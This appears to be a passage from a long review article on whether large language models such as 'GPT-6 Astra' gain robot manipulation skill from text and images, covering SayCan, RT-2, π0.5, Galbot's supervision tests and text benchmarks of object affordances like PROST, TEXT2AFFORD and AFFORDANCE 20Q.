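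Supporters of transfer can reply that such work is hard for everyone. Huxiu's September article points out that Physical Intelligence uses further reinforcement learning to get a robot to line up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Supporters can also reply that the limit on movements is partly to blame. Leet and colleagues cite tests by Jia and colleagues in which Astra worked on physical arms without such a tight limit, and could write programs as well as give movements. The tasks included assembly and towel folding, and Astra succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight set-ups, although this took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

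These replies only partly answer the objection. DM0.5 succeeded four times as often as Astra on RoboDojo's precision tasks, so training on robot data seems to supply something Astra lacked in September. Tests of precise motion give more direct evidence of what that is.

The other common objection is speed. π0.5 needs tens of milliseconds for a decision that takes Astra many seconds. One experimenter had Astra directly set the joints of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per second of walking. About five seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, and the simulator was paused during each one. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) mentions a trial in which putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes spent so long reasoning with an arm stretched out that the motors overheated and the trial had to end.

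Slowness limits the uses of such a robot, but it is weak evidence against transfer. A chess player who needs an hour per move may still know which move is best. Speed is also improving. Leet and colleagues found that the best rate rose from 12.4 completed stages an hour with models released in July to 54.4 with models released in September. The fastest set-up, a version of Astra that OpenAI runs at extra speed, was also the most expensive, at $4.51 per stage.

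A model can avoid the problem by writing a control program beforehand, which then runs without waiting for the model. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE system, a language model writes a program, runs it, finds out why it failed and revises it. ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that with GPT-6 Astra writing the programs, ASPIRE reached 99% on 80 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Pro benchmark overnight. But the model doesn't control the robot directly, and the repeated trials are a form of practice, so the result can't be credited to reading alone.

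Roboticists disagree about how much a single large model could do. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything", because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a small local model whenever its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thought it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action.

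Shen and Zhang may both be right, because Shen's doubts are mostly about running Astra on a working robot, while Zhang was talking about what a future model could do. Neither says that a model can't learn from text and images where to put a gripper. Haoxiang You of Yale said in October, "Currently it's not very useful", but added that its abilities had shocked people.

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, went much further. He said that his greatest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that GPT-7 might more or less solve robot intelligence in 2027. He isn't neutral, because Unitree mainly makes robot bodies, which become more valuable if buyers can add a capable model cheaply, and its share price rose by more than 70% in the last two weeks of October. But his engineers had tried Astra themselves and got a robot to paint and play Go without any training.

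### Whether Astra learned from robot data

This evidence supports transfer from text and images only if Astra learned to handle objects mainly from them. If OpenAI also trained it on a large collection of robot recordings, its success may show only that training on robot data works, which nobody disputes. NVIDIA tested Astra "without fine-tuning on robot data", which means that the testers added no such training, but OpenAI may have already done so.

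Astra's success can't decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. By Bayes' rule, a success changes the odds that robot data played little part by this factor:

P(success | little robot data) / P(success | much robot data)

Robot data should only help, so the factor is at most about 1. When a model's training is unknown, even impressive success therefore gives no reason to prefer the explanation from text.

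OpenAI's public statements don't resolve this question. In November the company moved its robotics researchers into other teams. A spokesperson told Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had assumed the best route to robotics was to build on video-generating models such as Sora. Since then, the spokesperson said, it had become clear that general-purpose models, including Astra, could be applied to robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". The explanation suggests that OpenAI did not set out to make Astra a robot controller, but it does not describe the training data. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, which may have been another reason for the change.

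Other reports suggest that Astra's physical abilities come from robot data. Huxiu's November article attributes them to "embodied data" that OpenAI bought. According to research by the Japanese broker Nomura, cited in the article, OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of this data between September 2025 and August or September 2026, or about 70% of the US supply.

If Nomura is right, the purchases make that explanation plausible, but they don't establish it. OpenAI had rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and was developing a humanoid robot, so it had another use for the data. Some of the purchases may also have come too late for a model released on 3 September. Huxiu's November article gives no evidence that any of the recordings were used to train Astra.

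The content of the recordings also matters. The data that companies sell for training robots includes first-person video of people doing physical tasks. A model trained on such video learns where hands go, but not the joint angles or forces of any robot. Supporters of the view could reasonably count this as evidence for it, since the model would still have learned by watching. Recordings of robot commands and their results would be harder to count as support, because they come close to the practice that the model is supposed to do without.

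Wang Qian, founder and chief executive of the Chinese company X Square Robot, doubts that a foundation model can acquire physical skill by generalising from other fields. He thinks that intelligence is in the data and that a model only distils it. If so, Astra's skill would be a sign that OpenAI had used physical data. But this argument assumes the point in dispute, and X Square sells the kind of specialised model that Astra threatens. Jin Ge, who runs another Chinese robotics company, took Astra as proof that training on either physical or non-physical data improves performance on the other. If he is right, it may make little sense to ask which kind of data produced Astra's skill.

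Results for another model suggest that testing Astra on a robot it can't have seen before would not rule out earlier robot training. *RoMA* (2026) describes a vision-language model that practised in simulators and then succeeded in 472 of 1,200 attempts (39.3%) on RoboLab-120, although the simulator, scenes and gripper were new to it. A similar model trained only on the LIBERO benchmark succeeded in 22.1%. Practice on one robot can therefore carry over to another, so Astra's success with an unfamiliar arm is compatible with a great deal of earlier practice on other robots.

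Better evidence comes from a model whose maker has said what it was not trained on. In July, Anthropic wrote that "a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training" could, on a good run, pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove, using tools it wrote or downloaded. This suggests that general training transfers to some extent, though "on a good run" implies that the model was unreliable. Anthropic added that reliability was improving with each generation of models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Astra in RoboCurve's tests. That result would strongly support transfer if Opus 5.5 also had no robotics training, but Anthropic's statement describes the models of July.

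On RoboDojo, Astra did best relative to DM0.5 on open tasks and generalisation, and worst on precision. General knowledge should help most with unfamiliar scenes or requests, and practice with tasks that require accuracy to within a few millimetres. Even GPT-5.5, which failed nearly everything else, did as well as DM0.5 on the open tasks. So general training probably accounts for much of Astra's advantage on those tasks, even if robot data helped it to aim the gripper. However, robot data more varied than DM0.5's could produce a similar pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the physical recordings and test both versions on the same arm.

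## The view that language proposes actions and a trained controller makes them possible

Engineers can use a language model to direct a robot without settling whether the model has any physical skill of its own, as long as a trained policy makes the movements. Google's researchers gave reasons for this arrangement in 2022 that apply even to tasks requiring much less speed and dexterity than catching a falling cup.

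### Why divide the work

A language model will have learned that a spilled drink calls for a sponge or a cloth, because this is true in nearly every kitchen and people have often written it down. That knowledge doesn't establish whether a particular robot can grasp the sponge in front of it. If engineers retrain the grasping policy and its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the existing text about sponges stays the same, so the new rate can only be found through trials on that robot.

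On this view, a model can learn general judgements about objects from text, and only judgements about what a particular robot can do in its current situation require training on a body. Robot time is scarce, so it would be wasteful to use it to learn that sponges absorb drinks. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody is likely to collect as many robot recordings in the near future as there are texts and images on the web.

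### How SayCan chooses a skill

Ahn and colleagues' kitchen robot used a system called SayCan. Its language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could not take images. SayCan gives PaLM a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, because PaLM might otherwise suggest using a vacuum cleaner the robot doesn't have. SayCan then calculates the probability PaLM assigns to each description as the next step. For "find a sponge", that is the probability of "find", times the probability of "a" after "find", times the probability of "sponge" after "find a".

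SayCan then multiplies this figure by the learned estimate that the skill will succeed:

score = *p*(description | instruction, steps so far) × *p*(success | current state)

The product follows from two assumptions. A skill that fails makes no progress on the instruction, and a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it. The chance of progress is then the chance of success times that probability.

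Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is in a corridor with no sponge in sight.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would score picking up the sponge highest, but the product is highest for finding a sponge first. Once the robot has found one, SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the model's input and scores every skill again. The model might now give 0.80 to picking up the sponge, and the estimated chance of success might rise to 0.85 because the sponge is in view, for a product of 0.68. This repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

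In the same table, "go to the table" scores higher than "pick up the sponge", although the language model gives it a sixth of the probability of being the right step. This is a weakness, because if "find a sponge" were missing from the list, the robot would drive to the table just because it is good at driving. The second assumption is also doubtful, because a sentence's probability depends partly on how common its wording is, not just on whether the step would help.

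The estimates of success were approximate too. Policies that imitated human demonstrations worked better than those trained by reinforcement learning, but imitation doesn't produce an estimate of success, so Ahn and colleagues took the estimates from reinforcement learning even when an imitation policy moved the arm.

### What each part contributed in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, and three people judged each result. A plan counted as correct if at least two of them thought the chosen skills would achieve the instruction, whether or not the robot performed them successfully. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. So planning was almost as accurate in the real kitchen, but the trained skills were noticeably less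 reliable there.

SayCan planned 84% of instructions correctly, while the language model alone, without the estimates of success, planned 67% correctly. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions that depended on what the robot had already done, such as putting a can on the counter when it might already be holding the can. Ahn and colleagues did not report how many instructions the robot would have completed without the estimates, so the effect of the estimates on handling is unknown.

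The language model mattered even more. A policy that received the whole instruction directly completed none of the 101 instructions. Matching each instruction to the most similar known command raised the completion rate to 9%. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model, FLAN, while keeping the same skills, lowered the rate from 74% to 61%. One advantage of dividing the work this way is that engineers can improve the robot by swapping in a better language model without retraining the controller.

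Better planning does not help if the arm can't do what the plan requires. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. The plans correctly called for opening the drawer before putting a can in it, but the arm usually failed at some step.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they are hard to apply to current models because PaLM could not process images. Its only information about the room came from the success estimates, so part of what they supplied was information about the robot's surroundings rather than about its body. A model that takes images could detect from an image that there was no sponge in the corridor.

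SayCan also can't do anything that isn't on its list. For example, Kemmeren, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) point out in *Which objects help me to act effectively?* that it could not twist the cap off a water bottle. They tried describing the robot's body in words to a language model, GPT-3.5, instead. In its answers, a 5 kg robot could stand on a book or a wooden stool, while a 50 kg robot could stand on neither but could use a plastic stool. The answers changed with the body, as they should, but it is odd that a plastic stool would hold 50 kg when a wooden one would not. Testing both stools with a real robot might well give a different result.

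### RT-2 and the merging of the two parts

In SayCan, the policies that move the arm learn nothing from the language model. If a policy was never trained on egg separators, the language model's training on text about them does not help the policy handle one. Brohan and colleagues addressed this by training a single model for both language and control, which they called a vision-language-action model.

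RT-2 represents robot movements as text. It divides the range of each of the seven numbers in a gripper movement into 256 steps and adds one number to indicate whether the task is finished, so each command is a string of eight integers. If the range along one axis were 10 cm, each step would be about 0.4 mm. A vision-language model can learn to output these integers the same way it learns to output words. Brohan and colleagues trained the model on robot demonstrations and web data together so that it would retain what it had learned from the web.

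The web knowledge made no difference on familiar tasks. The two main versions of RT-2 succeeded in 91% and 93% of attempts, and RT-1, an earlier policy without that knowledge, succeeded in 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, the two versions of RT-2 each averaged 62%, while RT-1 averaged 32%. The gap widened for instructions that relied on ideas absent from the robot data, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, or a can to the person with glasses. The better version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these attempts, and RT-1 in 17%.

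RT-1 was also a far smaller model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web knowledge. Brohan and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2, which succeeded in 44% of attempts under unfamiliar conditions with web training and 9% without it. But the 9% probably underestimates how well a model can do with robot data alone, since RT-1 did much better with the same data. A 5-billion-parameter model may have been too large to train well on it.

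RT-2 gained no new movements from the web. It could pick, push and place objects because the demonstrations included those skills, and web knowledge let it apply them to new objects. With extra training to write a short plan first, it chose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer. This was a good general judgement about affordances, but RT-2 only had to pick the rock up, and Brohan and colleagues list tool use among the things it did badly. It was also poor at wiping, folding towels and grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle. When asked to push a pen, a smaller version trained to push blocks around a table went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the edge.

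RT-2 has trouble grasping objects by their handles. This is unlikely to be because its training data lacked information about what handles are for, since many pictures on the web show people holding mugs by them. The failure supports the view that the trained controller limits what the robot can do, even when one model handles both language and control.

### π0.5 and its successor

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, kept the two decisions but had the same model make both. Given the camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces the movements for that subtask, using a smaller set of weights reserved for motion, and sends the robot new target positions 50 times a second. In probabilities:

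*p*(movement, subtask | images, instruction) = *p*(movement | images, subtask) × *p*(subtask | images, instruction)

This resembles SayCan's product, but neither factor in π0.5 estimates whether the robot will succeed at a subtask, such as picking up the pillow. π0.5 can avoid impossible subtasks only because it has images of the room and has learned from recordings which subtasks people chose in similar situations.

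π0.5's training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and the web. The model could put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket in homes that were not in its training data.

Black and colleagues then removed one source of training data at a time. Without the data from other robots, π0.5 did significantly worse at housework in mock homes. Without the web data, it did about as well as before on these tasks, but it chose worse subtasks and did worse when asked to handle kinds of object absent from the robot data. The web data helped with what to pick up and when, and the robot data helped with how, roughly as RT-2's results would suggest.

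But another test of π0.5 complicates the idea that a language model should propose the actions. π0.5 carried out the movements each time, while different planners chose the subtasks. π0.5 did best when it chose its own, followed by a version that had learned to predict subtasks in training but did not write any during the test. A human expert did slightly worse than π0.5, and GPT-4, which was given a description of the task and a list of common subtasks, did worst. Robot data apparently helps a model choose sensible next steps as well as carry them out. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and a current model might do far better.

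Physical Intelligence released a successor to π0.5 in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a 4-billion-parameter language model from Google with an 860-million-parameter component for movement. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model recombines skills from different tasks. One robot folded laundry although the company had no recordings of that robot doing so. If such recombination becomes reliable, robot data will be enough to train models for many more tasks than anyone has recorded. In October, however, Physical Intelligence was still offering its latest models mainly as a starting point for customers to fine-tune on data uploaded from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

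### Astra with and without a trained policy

GPT-6 Astra can either command a robot itself or supervise a policy, which made it possible to test the division directly. In September 2026, Galbot's team compared the two arrangements in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. When Astra supervised tasks with grippers, the policy π0.5 proposed 50 small steps at a time. Astra then either let the robot perform the first few steps or replaced them with a short correction of its own.

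The table gives success rates for handling objects, except in the row for robot hands, which gives average scores out of 100 with credit for partial progress.

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Robot hands, 10 tasks | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
| RoboCasa, 10 household tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 32% | 22% | 40% |
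| RoboCasa, 5 new combinations of household skills | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Each method had only five attempts per task, and the π0.5 figure on RoboDojo comes from published results, not from these attempts. Small differences are therefore weak evidence, including the combination's overall lead over Astra alone on RoboCasa (38.7% to 33.3%). The larger differences track whether π0.5 had trained on the tasks. Adding it helped a great deal where it had, as on RoboDojo and with robot hands, but Astra did as well or better alone where the tasks were new to π0.5.

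When the combination worked, the policy did most of the moving. On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the steps came from π0.5 and the rest from Astra, and with robot hands Astra's share was 12%. In one trial, two robot hands had to stack disks on a peg. π0.5 was about to let go of a disk too early, so Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk until it touched the stack, and handed control back to π0.5 to release it. This is close to the division of work that the view's supporters consider ideal.

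Supervision hurt performance in other cases. In another disk-stacking trial, two of Astra's corrections moved the disk away from the peg, and the robot recovered only when π0.5 took over again. On a RoboCasa task of setting up a mug at a coffee machine, π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five attempts, but the combination failed all five. Supervision also made results worse on the standard tasks in Anthropic's July tests. A supervisor has to judge when a policy is about to fail, which also requires knowing what a particular robot can do.

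Galbot's other tests involved less handling but show how much the interface matters. When Astra only had to choose forward steps and turns, it followed 92% of one set of route instructions through simulated buildings, compared with 72% for the best specialised systems. When trained controllers controlled a humanoid's balance, Astra completed 50 of 60 tasks that involved picking up, carrying or handing over objects.

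Astra did very badly when it had to design the walking motion itself. Another trained program made the robot's joints follow the paths Astra set, but Astra had to produce 1,625 consistent numbers for every half-second of motion. None of its five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal. PASSAGE, a learned planner for the same robot, reached it in 13 seconds.

### Whether faster models would end the division

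Speed is part of the case for dividing the work. In its last attempt at the obstacle course, Astra took an average of 39.86 seconds per decision, while PASSAGE took about 0.08 seconds. Astra made 250 decisions for 30 seconds of movement, which meant about two and three-quarter hours of waiting. It would have to be more than 300 times faster to control the robot this way in real time. A large model can already avoid most of this delay by leaving fast movements to a policy, and if speed were the only problem, the policy would become less necessary as models got faster.

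But Galbot's team paused the simulator while Astra was deciding, so slow answers could not have made the robot fall, and Astra still failed. A test of turning objects within a robot hand supports the same conclusion. Astra held on to a block in all five attempts but hardly moved its fingers to new positions, and it kept the block at the required angle for only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a policy trained for that task. To turn a block, some fingers have to let go while others hold it, which seems to have been harder for Astra than keeping still.

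This is good evidence that trained controllers supply something besides speed, although the comparison was not quite even. The policy had been trained on the task and could adjust the fingers at every step, whereas Astra often had to commit to several steps at once. Cost may also have limited Astra indirectly, because Galbot's team could afford only five attempts at the obstacle course. Astra had begun to stay upright and move forward by the fifth, and the team could have given a cheaper model more practice.

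For picking and placing, dividing the work between a language model and a trained controller now looks more like a response to the weaknesses of earlier models. SayCan needed a separate estimate of whether an action would succeed because PaLM had no visual input and no information about the robot. Astra had visual input from the table and could correct its own mistakes, and on RoboLab it completed 49 of 50 attempts without a trained policy. Adding the trained policy π0.5 gave Astra many poor suggestions to review.

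SayCan's formula will outlast that arrangement. Any agent choosing an action must consider whether the action would help and whether it would work, however fast the agent thinks. The formula doesn't require two programs, and π0.5 already makes both choices with one. It is harder to tell whether a model without training on robots can learn to judge what will work. Results from RT-2 and π0.5 can't settle this because both models had such training, and how much Astra had is unknown.

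Engineers may keep separate controllers even if a general model no longer needs them. Working alone, Astra used about 1.13 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on its 50 attempts at RoboDojo, or about 23 million per attempt. When π0.5 did most of the moving, the total fell by 45%. It did not fall further because Astra still had to read and check nearly everything π0.5 proposed. On RoboCasa, Astra received more requests with π0.5 (8,941 recorded) than without it (7,910). The savings would be much larger if Astra could tell in advance which proposals it didn't need to check.

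## Whether text tests measure reasoning about objects or recall

Years before language models could control a robot arm, researchers used written questions to test what the models had learned about objects. These tests are cheap and need no robot, but a right answer can be hard to interpret. A model may answer correctly that a knife cuts because its training text repeated this thousands of times, or because it can work out that a thin, hard edge would cut. The difference matters most for unusual uses, such as cutting string with a broken tile, because there is much less text about them to recall.

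### How the tests work

In the oldest format, researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. In an item Millhouse and colleagues describe, Tom is tired of blowing on some coals, so he grabs either a newspaper or a rock to fan the flames. The model passes if it gives the newspaper version the higher probability. The format suits early models that could only predict text, because the model doesn't have to follow instructions. But as in SayCan, a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, so a model could pass just because people grab newspapers more often than rocks. Researchers can control for this as Glenberg and Robertson did, by adding a sentence in which the rock is the sensible choice.

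Multiple-choice tests are simpler to score. A typical question might ask which of a mug, a cushion, a sock and a sponge is most likely to break if dropped. A yes-or-no question might ask whether a person can sit on a stool. Both give the model the object's name, so it can answer from what people usually write about mugs or stools.

In a newer format, the model isn't told what the object is. It receives a list of possible uses, only one of which fits, and asks yes-or-no questions about the object's material and shape. If it learns that the object is rigid, metal and pointed at one end, it should choose "pierce through" over "absorb liquid", even if it hasn't guessed that the object is a knife.

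### Tests of earlier models

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, used more than 200,000 human annotations to test whether models connected objects with their properties and affordances. They also tested inferences between affordances and properties, for example that something people can drive probably needs fuel. They concluded that the models had learned only associations that people write down explicitly. Many texts mention that boats need fuel, but few state the general rule that things people drive usually need fuel.

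Two years later, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) generated 18,736 multiple-choice questions from 14 templates for *PROST*. The questions covered ten physical concepts, including whether things roll, stack, bounce or break. They checked for shortcuts by changing the order of the options and by swapping "most" for "least". A model that just picks the object whose name goes best with "break", such as a mug, will give the same answer to "most likely to break" and "least likely to break", so it will get half of these questions right without comparing the objects.

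The models tested in 2021 were sensitive to the order of the options and struggled when the superlative in a question changed, as from "most" to "least". More parameters and more training text helped only minimally. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that a lack of real-world experience limits what models can learn about physics. But a model that can't handle the word "least" would also fail questions about prices or populations, so part of the problem was probably understanding the wording of the questions.

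*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones et al., 2022) repeated Glenberg and Robertson's experiment on three newer models: BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which predict missing words, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Only GPT-3 distinguished workable uses of objects from unworkable ones, and it accounted for a third of the effect that workability had on people's ratings. Jones and colleagues inferred that people understand language using processes that go beyond word statistics.

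Even a third may be too high, because Glenberg's earlier examples had been in print since 2000 and may have been in GPT-3's training data. Jones told the workshop that there was no way to know. If GPT-3 had not seen them, the result counts against the view that affordances can't be learned from text, because GPT-3 captured, from text alone, some of what the word-counting program of 2000 had missed.

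*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed of the earlier tests. It has 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object mentioned in it. For each pair, trained annotators judged whether a person could do each of 15 things to the object, such as lift it, sit on it or pour from it. Three people made each of the 35,520 judgements. In one item, the sentence says that all the women in India wear bangles, and the model is asked whether a person can grasp bangles. The test includes sentences because context can change the answer, since an apple in a tree can roll but an apple in a company's logo can't.

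Untrained people judged about 88% of a sample correctly. Without examples to learn from, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 scored 41%, Llama-3-8B 36% and Falcon-40B 43%. Some of the mistakes look like pure word association. One model's top suggestion for "table salt" was to sit on it, and a model suggested looking through "the window sill".

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the scoring was very strict. An action that applied to an object counted as correct only if the model scored it above every action that didn't apply. About two of the 15 actions applied to the average object, so each had to outscore about 13 others. A model that answered 90% of the individual questions correctly, with its errors spread at random, would succeed only 0.9 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 23% of the time. If the 88% for people is a share of individual judgements, the two figures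 can't be compared. The scoring may also explain why RoBERTa, a far weaker model than ChatGPT, scored 55%, since RoBERTa gave each action a graded score while ChatGPT could only say yes or no.

Newer models have since overtaken every model in these four studies. OpenAI has gone from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. All nine models in Leet and colleagues' bowl task, including Astra, identified the right grip, which takes much more than associating bowls with lifting. The scores above are therefore out of date, although small models still found PROST hard in 2024. Adak and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B answered 36% of its questions correctly, and 42% after they trained it on their own affordance data.

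### Hiding the object's name

All four tests name the object, so none can rule out that a model has recalled what the object is for. In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the name by turning the test into a game of Twenty Questions. They built 1,009 games from 454 everyday objects and 59 affordances. They left out uses that nobody could infer from an object's physical properties, such as heating food in a microwave oven, which depends on a hidden part.

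In each game, the model gets eight possible affordances and must pick the one that fits a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about material, shape, size and surface. A second model rejects any question about what the object is for or what kind of thing it is, and answers the rest from a written description. The game ends when the first model guesses, and a wrong guess loses.

The table gives results for people and all 15 models. The last column shows the scores when Jiang and colleagues added written rules about affordances to the model's instructions, a method explained below.

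| Player | Games won | Average questions in games won | Games won with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% | 18.8 | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 | 32.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9% | 17.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.8% | 16.9 | 31.2% |
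| Eight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 14.9–27.4% | 8.6–18.6 | 28.0–33.7% |

A blind guess would win 12.5% of games. A simple program that always asked the same 20 common questions won 24.8%, about the same as most of the small models. The human figure is approximate because it comes from five volunteers who played 30% of the games, but the best model was about 18 points below it.

Models did best when a single property was enough to determine the answer. They won 55.2% of the games in which the answer was that the object conducts heat, which a player can infer from knowing that it is metal. They won only 3.8% when the answer was that the object sinks in water, which is worse than random guessing. Sinking depends on the object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water, so a player needs to know more than one property.

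### Whether the game separates reasoning from recall

With the name hidden, a model can't go straight from "knife" to "cuts" and has to infer the use from the object's properties. To measure how much the name helps, Jiang and colleagues gave it to the models in 295 of the games and asked them to pick from the same eight affordances. The models chose correctly 54.6% to 75.6% of the time, far more often than when the name was hidden.

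A player could get round this by guessing the object from the answers and then recalling its uses. To test whether models did this, Jiang and colleagues showed each of four models the transcripts of 200 games it had won and asked it to name the object. The models were right in 3.5% to 9.2% of cases. So they had usually found the right use without being able to identify the object, which is good evidence that they weren't relying on its name.

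Jiang and colleagues also altered the properties in 30 games. In one, they made a bladed tool's material soft and flexible, so that the usual answer became wrong and another candidate became right. The four models won 30% to 50% of these games, about as many as before, and chose the old answer in at most 17%. Each game counts for more than three percentage points, so this test can't show small differences, but it does suggest that the models used the answers they got.

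The drop in scores when the name is removed is hard to interpret because the format changes too. A model given the name answers one multiple-choice question, while a model without it also has to think of good questions, remember the answers and decide when to stop. A better comparison would give the model a full list of the object's properties, without the name, and have it choose without asking questions first.

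There is good evidence that much of the models' difficulty was in asking questions. Jiang and colleagues measured in bits how much each answer narrowed the choice. An answer that rules out half of eight equally likely candidates is worth one bit, so three ideal questions would be enough to identify the right one (log₂ 8 = 3). The models gained some information from their first five questions, but the gain then fell towards zero as they kept asking. A program that always asked the question expected to provide the most information won 51.2% of games, more than any language model, after an average of 4.6 questions.

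Besides asking poor questions, the models sometimes made poor use of the answers. In one game, MiniMax-M2.5 had established early on that the object could pierce things and still guessed wrong. In another game with the same object, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough information after three questions but asked all 20 before guessing correctly. People had trouble too. Many ran out of ideas around the tenth question and picked from the two or three candidates they had left.

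The set-up may also have held back the stronger models. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room to reason before asking a question. The model that answered the questions agreed with human judges 93.4% of the time, so the chance that all the answers in an 18-question game were right was only about 29% (0.934¹⁸). But people played under the same rules, and replacing the answering model with GPT-5, which was slightly more accurate, changed the scores of six models by no more than 2.6 points. Wrong answers therefore probably explain little of the gap.

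The game also does not rule out recall. People write down general rules such as "sharp things cut" and "metal conducts heat", and a model that has learned a few hundred of them could do well by recalling the right one. Recalling a general rule would still be more useful than recalling facts about knives, because the same rule applies to a broken tile. The hardest affordances are the best test of reasoning in a stricter sense, since they require a model to combine several facts, and the models failed on them. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

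### Adding written rules

If the models lacked knowledge of how properties lead to uses, supplying that knowledge should help. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the language model Qwen3-14B write a rule for each affordance from examples in existing databases of common knowledge. It drafted a rule from one group of objects, checked it against a second group, and added an alternative for any object the rule missed. It repeated the process with a third group. Another step removed nonsensical terms, such as "cylinder" as a material.

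This produced 2,223 rules. One rule for piercing requires an object to have a part that is pointed, rigid and thin; tapered and metal; or long, cylindrical and metal. Before each game, a program looked for a rule that matched each of the eight candidates closely enough and added any it found to the player's instructions.

The rules raised the scores of all eight small models by 4 to 15 points but lowered those of most of the stronger models, mainly because the rules didn't cover every affordance. Win rates rose by 17.7 points on average in the 67.4% of games where there was a rule for the right answer, and fell by 25 points in the rest.

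The models seem to have used the presence of a rule as a hint. Without the rules, they chose a candidate that had one in the database 55% to 57% of the time, close to chance. When given the rules, they did so 84% to 87% of the time. This would improve their scores even if they ignored the rules' content. About four of the eight candidates had a rule, so guessing only among those would win about a quarter of the games in which the right answer had one, twice as many as guessing among all eight.

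The content of the rules probably also helped. When five of the seven wrong candidates had rules too, which made the hint nearly useless, the models still gained about 8 to 12 points. So the small models apparently lacked some knowledge that can be written in a line or two. The stronger models had less to gain from the rules and started with more correct answers that they could get wrong.

### What images add

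Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether models trained on images as well as text know more about what people learn through their senses than models trained only on text. They tested 30 models from 2024 or earlier, including some pairs in which developers had made a vision-language model by training a text-only model further on images. They asked all the models the same 1,400 multiple-choice questions in words, without showing any pictures. The questions included which fruit has the roughest skin, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

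Across four such pairs, training on images raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, compared with 86% for people. It had helped to draft the questions, which may have raised or lowered its score. The models did worst on questions about vision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, and 60% on visual ones, while people found the two kinds about equally easy.

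Many of the hard visual questions require picturing a change. If someone cuts the numeral 3 in half horizontally, the lower half opens to the left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it opens upwards. Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to training on still pictures with captions, which rarely describe what happens when something turns or folds. But text alone could fix part of the problem. Training GPT-4o mini on some of the questions raised its score on the rest from 58% to 79%, although the same training did little for the Qwen2 models. These questions test sensory and spatial knowledge rather than affordances, but a robot that has to turn a mug so that its handle faces the gripper needs much the same skill.

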